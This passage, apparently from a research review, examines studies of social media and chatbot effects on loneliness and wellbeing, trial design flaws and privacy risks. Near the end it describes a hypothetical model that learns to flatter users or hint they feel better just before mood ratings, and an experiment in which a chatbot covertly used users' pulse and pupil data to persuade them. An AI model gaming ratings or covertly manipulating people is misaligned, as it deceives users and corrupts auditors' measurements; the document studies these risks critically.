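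The timing matters too, because the result comes from the period before a bitter election, when Facebook may be more upsetting than in an ordinary spring.

The Facebook effect seemed to come from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25. The Instagram result fits what Haidt and Twenge say about young women. But these subgroup analyses were exploratory, and when a study divides people by age and sex on two platforms, some groups will probably stand out by chance.

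Haidt raises a more basic objection to such experiments in a post on After Babel, where he argues that social media harms a whole generation, including the young people who don't use it. A girl who quits Instagram alone may be worse off because her friends are still there, even if they would all be happier if everyone quit. If he is right, an experiment in which scattered individuals quit could find no benefit, or even harm, from leaving a harmful product. To test this, researchers would have to randomise whole schools or friendship groups. The problem is probably smaller for chatbots, because most people talk to them alone, but a chatbot that replaced conversations with friends would affect the friends as well.

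### Adding up the abstinence trials

Most other trials of leaving or cutting down on social media have been small, so researchers have pooled their results. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson did this in 2024 and concluded that average effects were "no different from zero". He said this finding undermined the causal claims of Haidt and Twenge. Shores of Academia's *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments* accused him of using an invalid design and erroneous data.

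Haidt and Zach Rausch sorted the same experiments by length. They argued that people who have just quit social media feel withdrawal, so trials of a week or less tend to show harm from quitting, while longer trials tend to show a benefit. If half of the trials found an effect of −0.15 and the other half found +0.20, the average of 0.025 would hide both effects. The explanation is plausible, but Rausch and Haidt divided the trials after the results were known, and long trials may differ from short ones in other ways, such as who takes part and how many people drop out.

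Later reviews still disagree. In 2025 Laura Lemahieu and colleagues pooled ten studies of abstinence and found no significant change in positive affect, negative affect or life satisfaction. That same year Kaitlyn Burnell and colleagues pooled a larger set of trials, including ones where people only cut down, and found a small improvement in wellbeing. The two reviews included different trials and addressed slightly different questions. Also, an average effect of 0.1 standard deviations can easily be statistically significant in one collection of small trials and not in another.

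### Failed replications and small effects

Few of the disagreements in this field are failed replications, though people often describe them that way. A replication fails when researchers repeat a study closely and get a different result. Twenge, Haidt and their colleagues reproduced Orben and Przybylski's results when they used the same settings, and the two large deactivation experiments both found small improvements in wellbeing.

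Small trials would contradict each other by chance even if they all used the same methods. Suppose that leaving Facebook improves wellbeing by 0.06 standard deviations and that many teams run trials with 100 people per group. Only about 7% of the trials will show a significant effect, and in a third, the people who left will report slightly lower wellbeing on average than those who stayed. Detecting the effect reliably would take about 4,400 people in each group.

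The remaining disagreement is largely about whether small effects matter, which more data can't resolve. If 15% of people score above a cut-off for depression and a product lowers everyone's wellbeing by 0.06 standard deviations, the share rises to about 16.4%. No one would notice a drop that small in a friend, but among a million users it puts about 14,000 more people above the cut-off. A regulator could reasonably care about those people, and a parent could reasonably decide that sleep and bullying deserve more attention.

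### The same designs with chatbots

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people in April and May 2025 for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*. About 10% used AI every day, and their odds of having at least moderate depressive symptoms were 1.29 times those of other people. Perlis and colleagues acknowledge that their results fit equally well with AI use causing depression, with depression leading people to use AI, and with neither.

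Some details make the first explanation less convincing. On a 27-point scale of depressive symptoms, people who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, but those who used it several times a day scored only 0.86 points higher. Personal use was linked to symptoms, while use for work or school was not, as one would expect if unhappy people turn to AI for comfort. The published summary emphasizes younger users, but the odds ratio was highest at ages 45 to 64 (1.54), and the link was not significant among people aged 18 to 24.

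Careless answers could also produce a link this small. The participants came from commercial panels that people join to take surveys. Suppose that 5% of them had clicked at random. Two of the seven options for AI use counted as daily, so about 29% of the random clickers would have been classed as daily users, and about 88% would have appeared to have at least moderate depressive symptoms. If 23% of everyone else had such symptoms, whatever their AI use, the rates would have been about 32% among daily users and 26% among other people, which match the survey's results before weighting and adjustment. Survey companies try to remove careless respondents, so the true share may be well below 5%.

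Surveying the same people repeatedly can show more about the order of events. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over 12 months. People who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey tended to use chatbots socially more often at the next, four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated afterwards. On a broader measure of social connection, low connection again predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict lower connection.

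The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots therefore holds with both measures, while the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier depends on a single question. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that social connection is a more stable trait and so harder to change. This may be right, but chance is another possible explanation, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory. They also asked about major events such as breakups and house moves. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, these events didn't predict more chatbot use, so they are unlikely to have caused the pattern. Hedrih also reports that only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

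*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lost even more participants. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and 439 of them answered again about a year later. Most of the loss occurred because around 700 people had left the website that recruited them, and the researchers could no longer contact them. At least nine in ten of those they could reach took part again.

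Still, the people who returned were less happy and less intensive users at the start than those who dropped out. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but they can't adjust for what happened to the missing people afterwards. Suppose half of the heavy users became happier over the year and half became sadder. If 25% of the happier group and 50% of the sadder group answered the follow-up, two-thirds of the heavy users in the data would have become sadder.

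The paper's subtitle says that sustained AI companionship "predicts" lower wellbeing, but how much people used the chatbot at the start had no significant direct link with their wellbeing a year later. The reported link is indirect. People who used the chatbot more at the start also tended to use it more a year later, and people who used it more at that point reported slightly lower wellbeing and less time with other people. The researchers measured later use, time with other people and later wellbeing in the same survey, so this part of the study has the same weakness as a one-time survey. People who had become unhappy or isolated during the year may have turned to their chatbots for that reason.

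Other studies of chatbots point in different directions:

- *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely, but that those who depended on it emotionally were lonelier. It was a single survey.
- *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Feeling supported by a chatbot predicted less loneliness later but also more social anxiety, which in turn predicted more loneliness. The version of the model that removes each person's usual level failed to produce a result.
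- Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes an analysis of Reddit posts in which users of the companion app Replika showed more signs of loneliness and depression than comparison groups. People may download a companion app just as their lives are getting worse, and the study measured words rather than feelings.

Even a randomised trial can include correlational evidence. In the MIT-OpenAI trial, people who chose to use ChatGPT more also reported worse outcomes, but nobody had assigned them to use it more.

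### What would have settled the disputes sooner

The two sides could have designed an analysis together before either saw the results. They would have had to agree in writing which control variables come before social media use and which come after, which subgroups to examine, and whose answers to count. Orben points out that preregistering an analysis of a public survey is unconvincing because researchers can't prove they haven't already looked at the data. A new trial doesn't have that problem, and researchers can use a specification curve to show how much the remaining choices affect the results.

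The two sides could also have agreed on the smallest effect that matters. If they had chosen 0.10 standard deviations, and the true effect were zero, a trial with about 1,700 people in each group would have had an 80% chance of ruling out anything larger in either direction. Without such an agreement, one side can call a result of 0.06 proof of harm while the other calls it proof of safety.

If studies had logged social media use from the start, researchers would not have had to argue about how accurately people remember it. Trials that lasted at least a month and asked about mood every few days could have tested whether people feel worse just after quitting and better later. Instead, reviewers have had to guess from a mixture of short and long trials.

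Finally, researchers should publish every trial, whatever the result. *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance* warns that studies without a significant result tend to go unpublished, so later reviews can't include them. Researchers should also share their data and code. Twenge, Haidt and their colleagues could find out exactly why their results differed from Orben and Przybylski's because the surveys and code were available. Critics can't trace such differences when a company publishes only a summary of its own chatbot study.

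## Randomised trials of chatbots: momentary mood and lasting wellbeing

Unlike surveys of people who choose to use chatbots, randomised trials can show whether chatbots make people lonelier. In 2025 and 2026, four research teams assigned people to chatbot conversations for two to four weeks and measured their wellbeing at the end. Two of the teams also measured mood around the conversations themselves, and both found that it improved without a matching improvement in wellbeing. In the largest trial, wellbeing got worse. The teams used quite different comparison conditions, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between their results.

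### How small an effect each trial could detect

A trial that finds no effect may just have been too small. If researchers measure the difference between two groups of n people in standard deviations, its standard error is √(2/n). The measured difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, about half of all trials would miss it by bad luck. For an 80% chance of finding it, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, so

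smallest detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n) = 2.8 × √(2/n).

The table applies this to the four trials and two others. One tested the companion app Replika on 183 people, and the other tested Flourish, a wellbeing app with an AI coach, on 486.

| Trial | Groups compared | People per group | Smallest detectable effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Daily AI conversations, usual behaviour | 4,000 (planned) | 0.06 |
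| Oxford-AISI | Warmer versions, colder versions | about 800 | 0.14 |
| MIT-OpenAI | Voice, text | about 327 | 0.22 |
| Flourish | App, waiting list | about 243 | 0.25 |
| UBC | Chatbot, human peer, journal | about 99 | 0.40 |
| Replika | Companion, word games | about 92 | 0.41 |

These figures don't adjust for people's starting scores. Adjusting for them lets a trial detect much smaller effects on wellbeing, because wellbeing changes little in a month. If first and last scores correlate at 0.88, the smallest detectable effect falls by about half, from 0.22 to 0.10 in the MIT-OpenAI trial. Even so, the smallest trials could easily miss effects of the size found in large studies of social media.

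### Five versions of one model

For the Oxford-AISI trial, Kirk and colleagues made five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from very cold to very warm. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised the topic, so that half of the participants discussed their feelings and personal lives and the other half debated British government policy. Finally, they randomised whether the model could draw on earlier conversations, but this made little difference to most results.

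Only the roughly 1,000 people who discussed personal matters marked the Affect Grid before and after each conversation. The others rated their support for the policy and how well informed they felt. The trial therefore can't show whether talking about one's feelings improves mood more than talking about rail fares. Its mood results compare warm and cold versions of the chatbot among people who discussed personal matters.

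In that group, valence after a conversation was 2.53 points higher on a 100-point scale with the relationship-seeking versions than with the relationship-avoiding ones (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 3.69), after adjustment for valence beforehand. This advantage seems to have shrunk over time. Adjusted valence fell by 0.12 points per session with the relationship-seeking versions and by 0.04 with the relationship-avoiding ones. At those rates, a gap of about 3.3 points in the first session would have narrowed to 1.8 by the twentieth. Only the first decline was statistically significant, but that alone doesn't prove that the two rates differ. The evidence is clearer for how engaging people found the model. The relationship-seeking versions' lead on that measure fell from 11 points to 4, because people tired of them and grew to like the relationship-avoiding ones.

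At the start and end of the month, everyone filled in questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connections. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into two scores, for emotional and social health. The difference between warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (−0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). The interval for emotional health is narrow, so any improvement from warmth over a month is probably smaller than 0.05 standard deviations.

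The topic of conversation had a slightly larger effect. After a month, people who discussed personal matters had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who debated policy (−0.11 to −0.01).

### One conversation or twenty

Everyone in these randomised groups talked to an AI model every weekday. If these conversations changed wellbeing by the same amount with every version of the model, comparing the versions would not reveal the change. Kirk and colleagues therefore ran a second trial, in which 1,506 other people had a single session with the model and answered the same questionnaires about a month later.

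People who had debated policy all month ended with better emotional health than people who had had one session, by 0.09 standard deviations. People who had discussed personal matters all month were no better or worse off than those with one session (0.01, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.07). Kirk and colleagues suggest that the personal conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something more beneficial. (The paper prints an interval of 0.08 to 0.25 for the policy result, which must be a mistake, because such an interval should be centred on the estimate of 0.09.)

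However, the researchers didn't randomise who joined which trial. Both groups came from the same pool, but people willing to commit to 21 sessions may differ from people who sign up for two. The month-long group also had a daily routine and earned £12 an hour throughout. The data fit the researchers' explanation no better than one in which the routine and the money improved everyone's emotional health by 0.09 standard deviations, the policy debates had no effect, and the personal conversations lowered emotional health by 0.08.

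Both trials included the goodbye task, at the end of the month in the first and at the end of the single session in the second. The researchers told participants that the servers were about to shut down, and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye were not paid for the extra time. Overall, 44% chose to say goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness at the end of their conversations than the rest (65.6 points out of 100, compared with 35.9).

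The choice to say goodbye is hard to interpret. On average, users of warm and cold versions said goodbye about equally often, because many users of the coldest version did so. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about the AI afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Some people may say goodbye out of affection, and others out of politeness or curiosity about how a cold chatbot will respond.

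Kirk and colleagues write that people were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one session, but their figure of 2.02 is an odds ratio. If 44% said goodbye after a month, the odds were 0.44/0.56, or 0.79. Halving those odds gives about 28% after one session, so people were about 1.6 times as likely to say goodbye after a month. The comparison between one session and a month also wasn't randomised.

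The randomised results show that people can come to want more of a chatbot without any gain in wellbeing. Relationship-seeking versions increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.8 points and their sadness when the week's conversations ended by 6.0 points. In this trial, a company would have been wrong to treat returning users as evidence of benefit.

### The danger of adjusting for time spent chatting

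There are two accounts of the MIT-OpenAI trial. Fang, Liu and colleagues published one in March 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomised whether people typed, spoke to a neutral voice or spoke to a more expressive one, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or on any subject. The March account reports that people who used either voice ended up less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed.

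In October the team revised the paper as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). Its abstract states, "No significant effects were detected from experimental conditions." The March analysis had controlled for how many minutes a day each person spent chatting. The revised analysis dropped that control, and neither the voices nor the topics had a detectable effect on loneliness or socialising.

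Controlling for age or loneliness at the start of a trial usually makes the analysis more careful, but time spent chatting is different because it came after random assignment and partly resulted from it. Participants who typed averaged 4.35 minutes a day, those with the neutral voice 5.56, and those with the expressive voice 6.16.

To see how this creates a false effect, imagine that voice has no influence on loneliness and only makes everyone chat for two minutes longer. Lonely people, who score 3, chat more than contented people, who score 2:

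| | Minutes a day | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Text, contented person | 4 | 2 |
| Text, lonely person | 6 | 3 |
| Voice, contented person | 6 | 2 |
| Voice, lonely person | 8 | 3 |

If each group is half lonely and half contented, both groups average 2.5, which correctly shows no effect. But controlling for time undoes the randomisation, because it compares different kinds of people who chatted for equally long. At six minutes, the person who typed is lonely and the person who spoke is contented, so voice appears to reduce loneliness by a full point.

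In a linear regression the error has a simple form:

adjusted effect = true effect − (extra loneliness per minute × extra minutes).

In the example, that is 0 − 0.5 × 2 = −1. In the March text, the coefficient for daily time is 0.03. If this is per minute, the neutral voice's extra 1.21 minutes would produce a false effect of −0.036 on loneliness, compared with the reported −0.04. The expressive voice's extra 1.81 minutes would produce −0.054, compared with the reported −0.03. The bias would then be large enough to account for the apparent benefit of both voices.

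The March p-values also look too small. An effect of −0.04 with a p-value of 0.005 implies a standard error of about 0.014. The standard error should be about twice that, given 327 people per group, a standard deviation of 0.77 at the start and a correlation of 0.88 between first and last scores. One possible cause is that the analysis counted each person's 28 days as separate observations.

The link between heavy use and worse outcomes remains in the revision, but it is only a correlation. Loneliness fell slightly across the trial as a whole, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that without a group that didn't use a chatbot, they can't tell whether ChatGPT or the season caused the fall.

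A subtler version of the same problem could affect mood ratings. In the Oxford-AISI trial, the researchers adjusted mood after each conversation for mood before it. This is harmless in the first session, because participants gave the earlier rating before they had used the model. By the tenth session, nine previous conversations could have influenced that rating. Suppose a warm version left its users 4 points lower than users of a cold version by the next morning, and each conversation then brought them back level. If the adjustment gives the earlier rating a weight of 0.5, the warm version will appear to improve mood by 2 points, even though it only reversed a drop that it had caused. Kirk and colleagues' results give no sign that this happened, but an auditor should also compare the versions on unadjusted mood *before* each conversation.

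### Twelve thousand French adults

The French trial is the only one of the four in which half of the participants, the control group, carried on as usual. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked the other half to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice. By the end, the people assigned to the conversations were lonelier than the control group and less satisfied with their lives, reported more depressive feelings, and ate more dinners alone.

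Participants in the chatbot group still seem to have enjoyed the conversations. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that they rated the conversations as pleasant, and as more pleasant on average than the control group did. That rating measures liking rather than mood. The comparison is also flawed, because anyone in the control group who had no such conversations had nothing to rate.

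The researchers had committed to most of this design in advance. Their analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), did not predict whether the conversations would help or harm. It gave reasons why they might help, such as putting worries into words and getting a response, and reasons why they might harm, such as dwelling on problems or replacing other people. The researchers measured loneliness with three questions, scored from 3 to 9 in total, and with a single rating from 0 to 10. To measure affect, they asked people to rate how happy and how depressed they had felt *yesterday*, so the trial has no measure of how anyone felt just after a conversation.

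According to the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), people in the control group kept using AI as usual and noted the days on which they had personal conversations. Some people in the other group will have skipped days or given up. The main analysis is an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares people by the group they were assigned to, whatever they did.

Researchers should count everyone assigned to a chatbot as part of the chatbot group, even those who never opened it. People who gave up after three days may have done so because the conversations upset them. Dropping them would leave the people who liked the experience most, and comparing those people with the whole control group would undo the randomisation.

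The price is a diluted estimate, as it is when an auditor randomises invitations to chat. Suppose that 80% of the people assigned to daily conversations had them, along with 20% of the control group. Assignment would then have changed the behaviour of 60% of people. If the difference between the groups were −0.06 standard deviations, the effect on the people whose behaviour changed would be

−0.06 / (0.80 − 0.20) = −0.10.

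This calculation assumes that assignment affects wellbeing only through the conversations. That assumption would fail if people resented the daily chore or felt guilty about neglecting it. The calculation also relies on participants' own counts of the days they complied. The researchers never saw the conversations, which protected participants' privacy but meant the counts could not be checked.

A trial this large can detect effects too small for anyone to notice. Osmonbekov reports 12,365 participants. With half of them in each group, a difference of 0.035 standard deviations would be statistically significant. The results were adverse across all categories of outcome, which makes the direction of the effect more convincing but does little to show its size. The outcomes also aren't independent, since a person who feels low on the day of the survey may give gloomier answers to every question.

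Dropout could also distort the results. The researchers allowed for a fifth of participants to miss the second survey. If more people in one group answered, the researchers planned to remove the surplus from the top of that group's scores, then from the bottom instead, to see how far the estimate could move in each direction.

The hardest problem in interpreting the trial is separating the effect of the AI from the effect of daily introspection. For a month, participants had to spend part of each day talking about their experiences, feelings and worries, which might make some people feel worse even if they used a notebook instead. Without a third group that wrote about the same subjects on paper, the trial can't distinguish the two effects. It does show what happens when someone urges a broad range of adults to confide in an AI every day, and the result is discouraging for companies that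 promote chatbots as a remedy for loneliness.

### A chatbot, a stranger and one sentence

In the UBC trial, 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks texting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting with a randomly chosen first-year student, or writing short journal entries. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, told 404 Media that it would have been "great" if chatbots could cure loneliness in such a group.

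UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students felt less negative after chatting with Sam, a chatbot, than after journaling. But on day 15, only the students who had texted another person were less lonely than at the start. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, so empathetic wording evidently wasn't what reduced loneliness.

The journal entry was a single sentence, so journaling involved very little activity. The better mood after a chat might come from spending several minutes on something absorbing, and a crossword might have worked as well.

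The loneliness result has two limitations. With about 99 students in each group, an analysis of final scores alone would have missed a chatbot benefit of 0.2 standard deviations about 70% of the time. Also, a significant fall in one group and a non-significant change in another don't show that the groups differ; researchers have to compare them directly to show that. According to the abstract on beSpacific, Sam didn't produce the same psychological benefits as a human peer, but the abstract presents this only as initial evidence that a peer "may be more effective".

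The human partner, a fellow first-year student, might also turn up in a lecture or suggest a coffee, which Sam could not do however good its replies were. Students with a human partner were the most likely to keep up the routine after the study ended. The trial therefore compares a chatbot with a possible new friend, which is a demanding standard but a fair one for the claim that chatbots can replace company.

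### Word games and waiting lists

Researchers distinguish active controls, such as journaling, from passive ones, such as carrying on as usual in the French trial. The Replika and Flourish trials show how much the choice could matter. In the Replika trial, people either talked to the companion or played word games for 21 days, and the companion had no significant effect on their social health or relationships. In the Flourish trial, students either got the app or joined a waiting list, and those with the app reported better wellbeing on several measures.

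The different comparison groups could explain why the Flourish trial found a benefit and the Replika trial didn't, even if the two chatbots work equally well. Suppose that any pleasant daily routine, including word games, improves wellbeing by 0.15 standard deviations, and that a chatbot adds another 0.05. The chatbot would then have an effect of 0.20 compared with a waiting list, but only 0.05 compared with word games. A trial with 92 people per group would almost always miss the smaller effect.

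A waiting list can also exaggerate a benefit. People who have signed up for help and been told to wait may be disappointed, or may put off other things that would have helped. Those who get the app know they have received the treatment being tested, which can cause the demand effects described earlier. Giving the control group word games reduces this difference but probably does not eliminate it, because few people expect a word game to improve their social lives.

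However, something other than the comparison group may explain the different results. Flourish's developers designed it to improve wellbeing, while Replika is a companion. The trials also recruited different people and measured partly different things. Chance alone could explain the difference. If Replika had a true effect of 0.25 standard deviations, a trial the size of the Replika trial would still miss it about 60% of the time. Only a trial that randomly assigned people to a chatbot, an active control or a waiting list could show how much of the benefit depends on the comparison group.

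Researchers can also use another chatbot as the active control. According to Knowledge at Wharton, De Freitas and his colleagues compared several bots. A deliberately useless one had no effect on loneliness, a helpful but unempathetic one reduced it a little, and a friendly, empathetic one reduced it most. All the participants knew they were using a chatbot, so these differences are better evidence that the friendly bot's manner mattered than a comparison with a waiting list would be. But they only apply to loneliness immediately after a conversation.

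### Why a better mood may not add up

The simplest explanation for the gap between mood and wellbeing is that the improvement in mood is too small and brief to show up in measures of wellbeing. Suppose that one conversation a day raises valence by 2.5 points out of 100 for half an hour. Over 16 waking hours, average mood rises by 2.5 × 0.5/16, or 0.08 points. No questionnaire about the past two weeks could detect that. This explanation fits the Oxford-AISI and UBC trials well, but it can't explain why the French participants got worse, because it predicts no lasting effect.

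Displacement could explain that. People who confide in a chatbot may feel less need to call a friend, which would fit the extra dinners alone in the French trial. The conversations were too short to take up the time for a dinner, so they would have to make people less inclined to seek company. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which people gave up AI, also suggests displacement. Two weeks after it ended, people who had taken the long break were still less lonely than the control group, by 0.16 standard deviations. People who had spent more time socialising by the middle of the break were also less lonely at the end, and the researchers attribute a small part of the effect to this. But they did not randomise socialising, and someone whose spirits lifted for another reason might both go out more and feel less lonely. Adjusting for minutes of chat has the same weakness.

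The idea that chatbots displace human contact is also hard to reconcile with the Oxford-AISI trial, where warm versions made people want more AI companionship without making their social health worse. Perhaps ten minutes a day with a cold version displaces as much human contact as ten minutes with a warm one. Or perhaps four weeks is too short for wanting more AI companionship to change people's habits.

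Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination". If chatbots do harm by prolonging rumination, personal conversations should do more harm than impersonal ones with the same model. The Oxford-AISI trial randomly assigned people to one kind or the other, and after a month, emotional health was slightly worse in the group that had personal conversations. The MIT-OpenAI trial found no such difference in loneliness. The results don't conflict, because the Oxford-AISI difference was only 0.06 standard deviations, and the MIT-OpenAI trial would usually have missed an effect that small, even after adjusting for people's initial scores.

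Another possible explanation is that people dislike being told to confide in a machine every day. In the French and Oxford-AISI trials, the researchers chose both the schedule and the general subject. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, people rated an AI partner above a human only if they had asked for an AI, which suggests that assigned conversations may do less good than chosen ones. If so, the harm to people who turn to a chatbot when they want to may be smaller than the French result suggests. Researchers could test this by asking everyone beforehand how much they want such conversations, then comparing the effect between keen and reluctant participants. The French plan specified comparisons by loneliness, age, sex, remote working and relationship status, but not by how much people wanted the conversations.

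The results may differ partly because the measures do. People may report a better mood out of politeness when asked straight after a friendly chat, but politeness shouldn't affect their answer when asked how often they ate dinner alone. If politeness accounted for most of the 2.5-point gain in the Oxford-AISI trial, there was little real improvement to carry over into wellbeing. The coldest versions became more appealing over the month, which counts slightly against this explanation because people had no obvious reason to become more polite to a cold machine. However, that result concerns how much people liked the chatbot rather than their mood.

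Mood after a conversation could be a quick substitute for a month-long trial only if chatbot versions that improve mood more also improve wellbeing more. One way to check is to randomise people among many versions, estimate both effects for each, and see whether they rise together. The Oxford-AISI trial came closest to this design, with five versions, and found a difference in mood between warm and cold ones but none in emotional health. With only five versions of one model, the trial can't rule out a relationship elsewhere. Until someone finds one, auditors have to measure wellbeing directly to make claims about it.

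## What each measure costs in privacy

Measuring wellbeing directly means asking thousands of people how lonely or depressed they feel and storing their answers. Bodily signals and transcripts can contain far more personal information, much of it irrelevant to an audit.

### What each instrument reveals

| Data | Usual holder | What else it can reveal | Possible use to increase engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
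| One mood rating | The auditor, or the chatbot company if the chatbot asks | Very little | Training the model to get high ratings |
| Weeks of timed ratings with activities | The auditor and the maker of the survey app | Sleep, working hours, time spent alone, signs of depression | Sending notifications when a user is usually low |
| Continuous heart rate | The auditor and the maker of the watch or ring | Exercise, illness, drinking, some heart conditions | Adapting replies to the user's arousal |
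| Full transcript | The chatbot company | Health, work, relationships, other people's secrets | Mentioning a user's worries to draw her back |

A single mood rating reveals little about a person, but eight prompts a day for four weeks produce up to 224 ratings. Combined with times and activities, these ratings can show when a user gets up, which evenings she spends alone and that her mood drops whenever she visits her father.

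A sensor that records heart rate once a second takes 57,600 readings in a 16-hour day. These can reveal poor sleep, a fever or a night of heavy drinking, and a more detailed recording of the pulse can reveal an irregular heartbeat. People who join a chatbot study may not expect to disclose any of this.

Transcripts reveal the most private information. A user may name her employer, describe her symptoms and repeat what her sister told her in confidence, although the sister never agreed to take part. Transcripts have so far been a poor guide to how the writer felt, so an auditor who only wants to know whether users feel worse can get a better answer, and intrude less, by asking them to rate their mood on a slider.

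Organisations that hold personal data can't always keep their promises to protect or delete it. In 2020 a hacker who had stolen therapy notes from the Finnish company Vastaamo threatened to publish them unless patients paid. In 2025 an American court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The court later ordered the company to give 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, to the news organisations suing it.

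### Using mood data to keep people chatting

Suppose a month of ratings shows that a user's mood usually falls to about 40 on Sunday evenings, and that she opens the chatbot on half of those evenings. An auditor needs this information to avoid crediting the chatbot with a recovery that would have happened anyway, but a marketing team could use it to send her a notification at nine o'clock every Sunday evening, when she is likely to feel low.

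A company could also train its model on mood ratings. The model might learn to make people feel better, but it might also learn to compliment users just before they give a rating or to hint that they must be feeling better by now. The ratings would then rise more than mood did, and an auditor could no longer trust them. Keeping audit data away from the product team therefore protects the measurement as well as the users.

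In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the online therapy company BetterHelp of promising its users privacy and then sharing their email addresses and information from a health questionnaire with Facebook and other companies for advertising. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million and didn't admit wrongdoing. An outside auditor can reduce the risk that a chatbot company will use mood ratings for marketing by holding the ratings and giving the company only group averages.

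### A persuasive chatbot with hidden sensors

Bodily data can also change a chatbot's replies. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it receives such data without the user's knowledge. They had 24 people hold four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo through a virtual-reality headset. In each six-to-eight-minute conversation, the chatbot argued against one of the participant's opinions on a subject such as education or the cost of living. The headset had a built-in pulse sensor and eye cameras, so participants couldn't see any difference when the software passed their heart rate and pupil size to the model.

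In two of the conversations, the model received these signals along with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. In the other two it received neither. Participants had one conversation of each kind without knowing about the sensing. The experimenter then told them that the chatbot would now read their heart rate and pupil size, and they had one more of each kind.

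Before the disclosure, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without it, a difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). After the disclosure, the difference was 0.33 points, which could be due to chance. Over all four conversations, people's opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it. (Three others started from a neutral opinion, so they had no opposing side.)

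The disclosure may have made the chatbot seem less persuasive, but there was no clear sign that it made opinions harder to change. Wei and colleagues can't separate the effect of the disclosure from the effect of conversation order, because the disclosure always came halfway through. Ratings could also have fallen in the second half because people grew tired of arguing. But the average rating dropped abruptly at the disclosure, which fits gradual fatigue less well.

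The experiment doesn't show that the chatbot understood anyone's feelings. In an earlier test, four researchers judged whether the model's replies adapted to the user's emotion. They saw adaptation in 251 of 252 judgements when the model had both the signals and the instructions, in 38 when it had only the instructions, and in 7 when it had only the signals. The model therefore needed some signal to visibly change its style, but that signal may not have had to come from the user. Sending the model another participant's pulse would test this.

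The chatbot's style itself may have persuaded participants. With sensing on, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off, and people may find a statement more convincing than another question. Participants also reported slightly more negative affect after the conversations with sensing (p = 0.050), but their valence ratings did not differ significantly, so this is weak evidence of an effect on mood.

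A university ethics committee approved the study. The chatbot argued about everyday opinions rather than participants' own health or money, participants could stop at any time, and the researchers explained the study to them at the end. These limits were sensible, but people still agreed to take part without knowing how the chatbot would use their pulse. The researchers misled them again after the disclosure, in one conversation where participants believed the chatbot was using their signals when it wasn't.

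Even people who were told about the sensing couldn't easily detect it. One participant knew the chatbot was using the signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with" them. Wei and colleagues recommend a permanent indicator that shows when a model is using bodily data, a way to turn off that use without losing the service, and a log of which signals reached the model and when. An auditor would need the log because the transcript wouldn't show that the chatbot had received anything except words.

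### Health data and emotion recognition in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data about health, including mental health. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection also covers data that reveal a sensitive fact only by inference. A score on a depression questionnaire is almost certainly health data. A single mood rating of 43 probably isn't, but a month of low ratings might be.

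Under the GDPR, an auditor needs a specific legal ground to process health data, such as a person's explicit consent or a research exemption with safeguards. The general data policy that Facebook relied on for its emotion experiment would not count as explicit consent. The GDPR also restricts reuse, so a company that collects ratings for an audit can't simply pass them to the team that writes its notifications.

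The EU's AI Act has separate rules for "emotion recognition", which it defines as the use of AI to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. The GDPR counts data as biometric only if they can identify a person. The AI Act doesn't have that condition, so heart rate, facial movements, tone of voice and typing rhythm can all count as biometric data.

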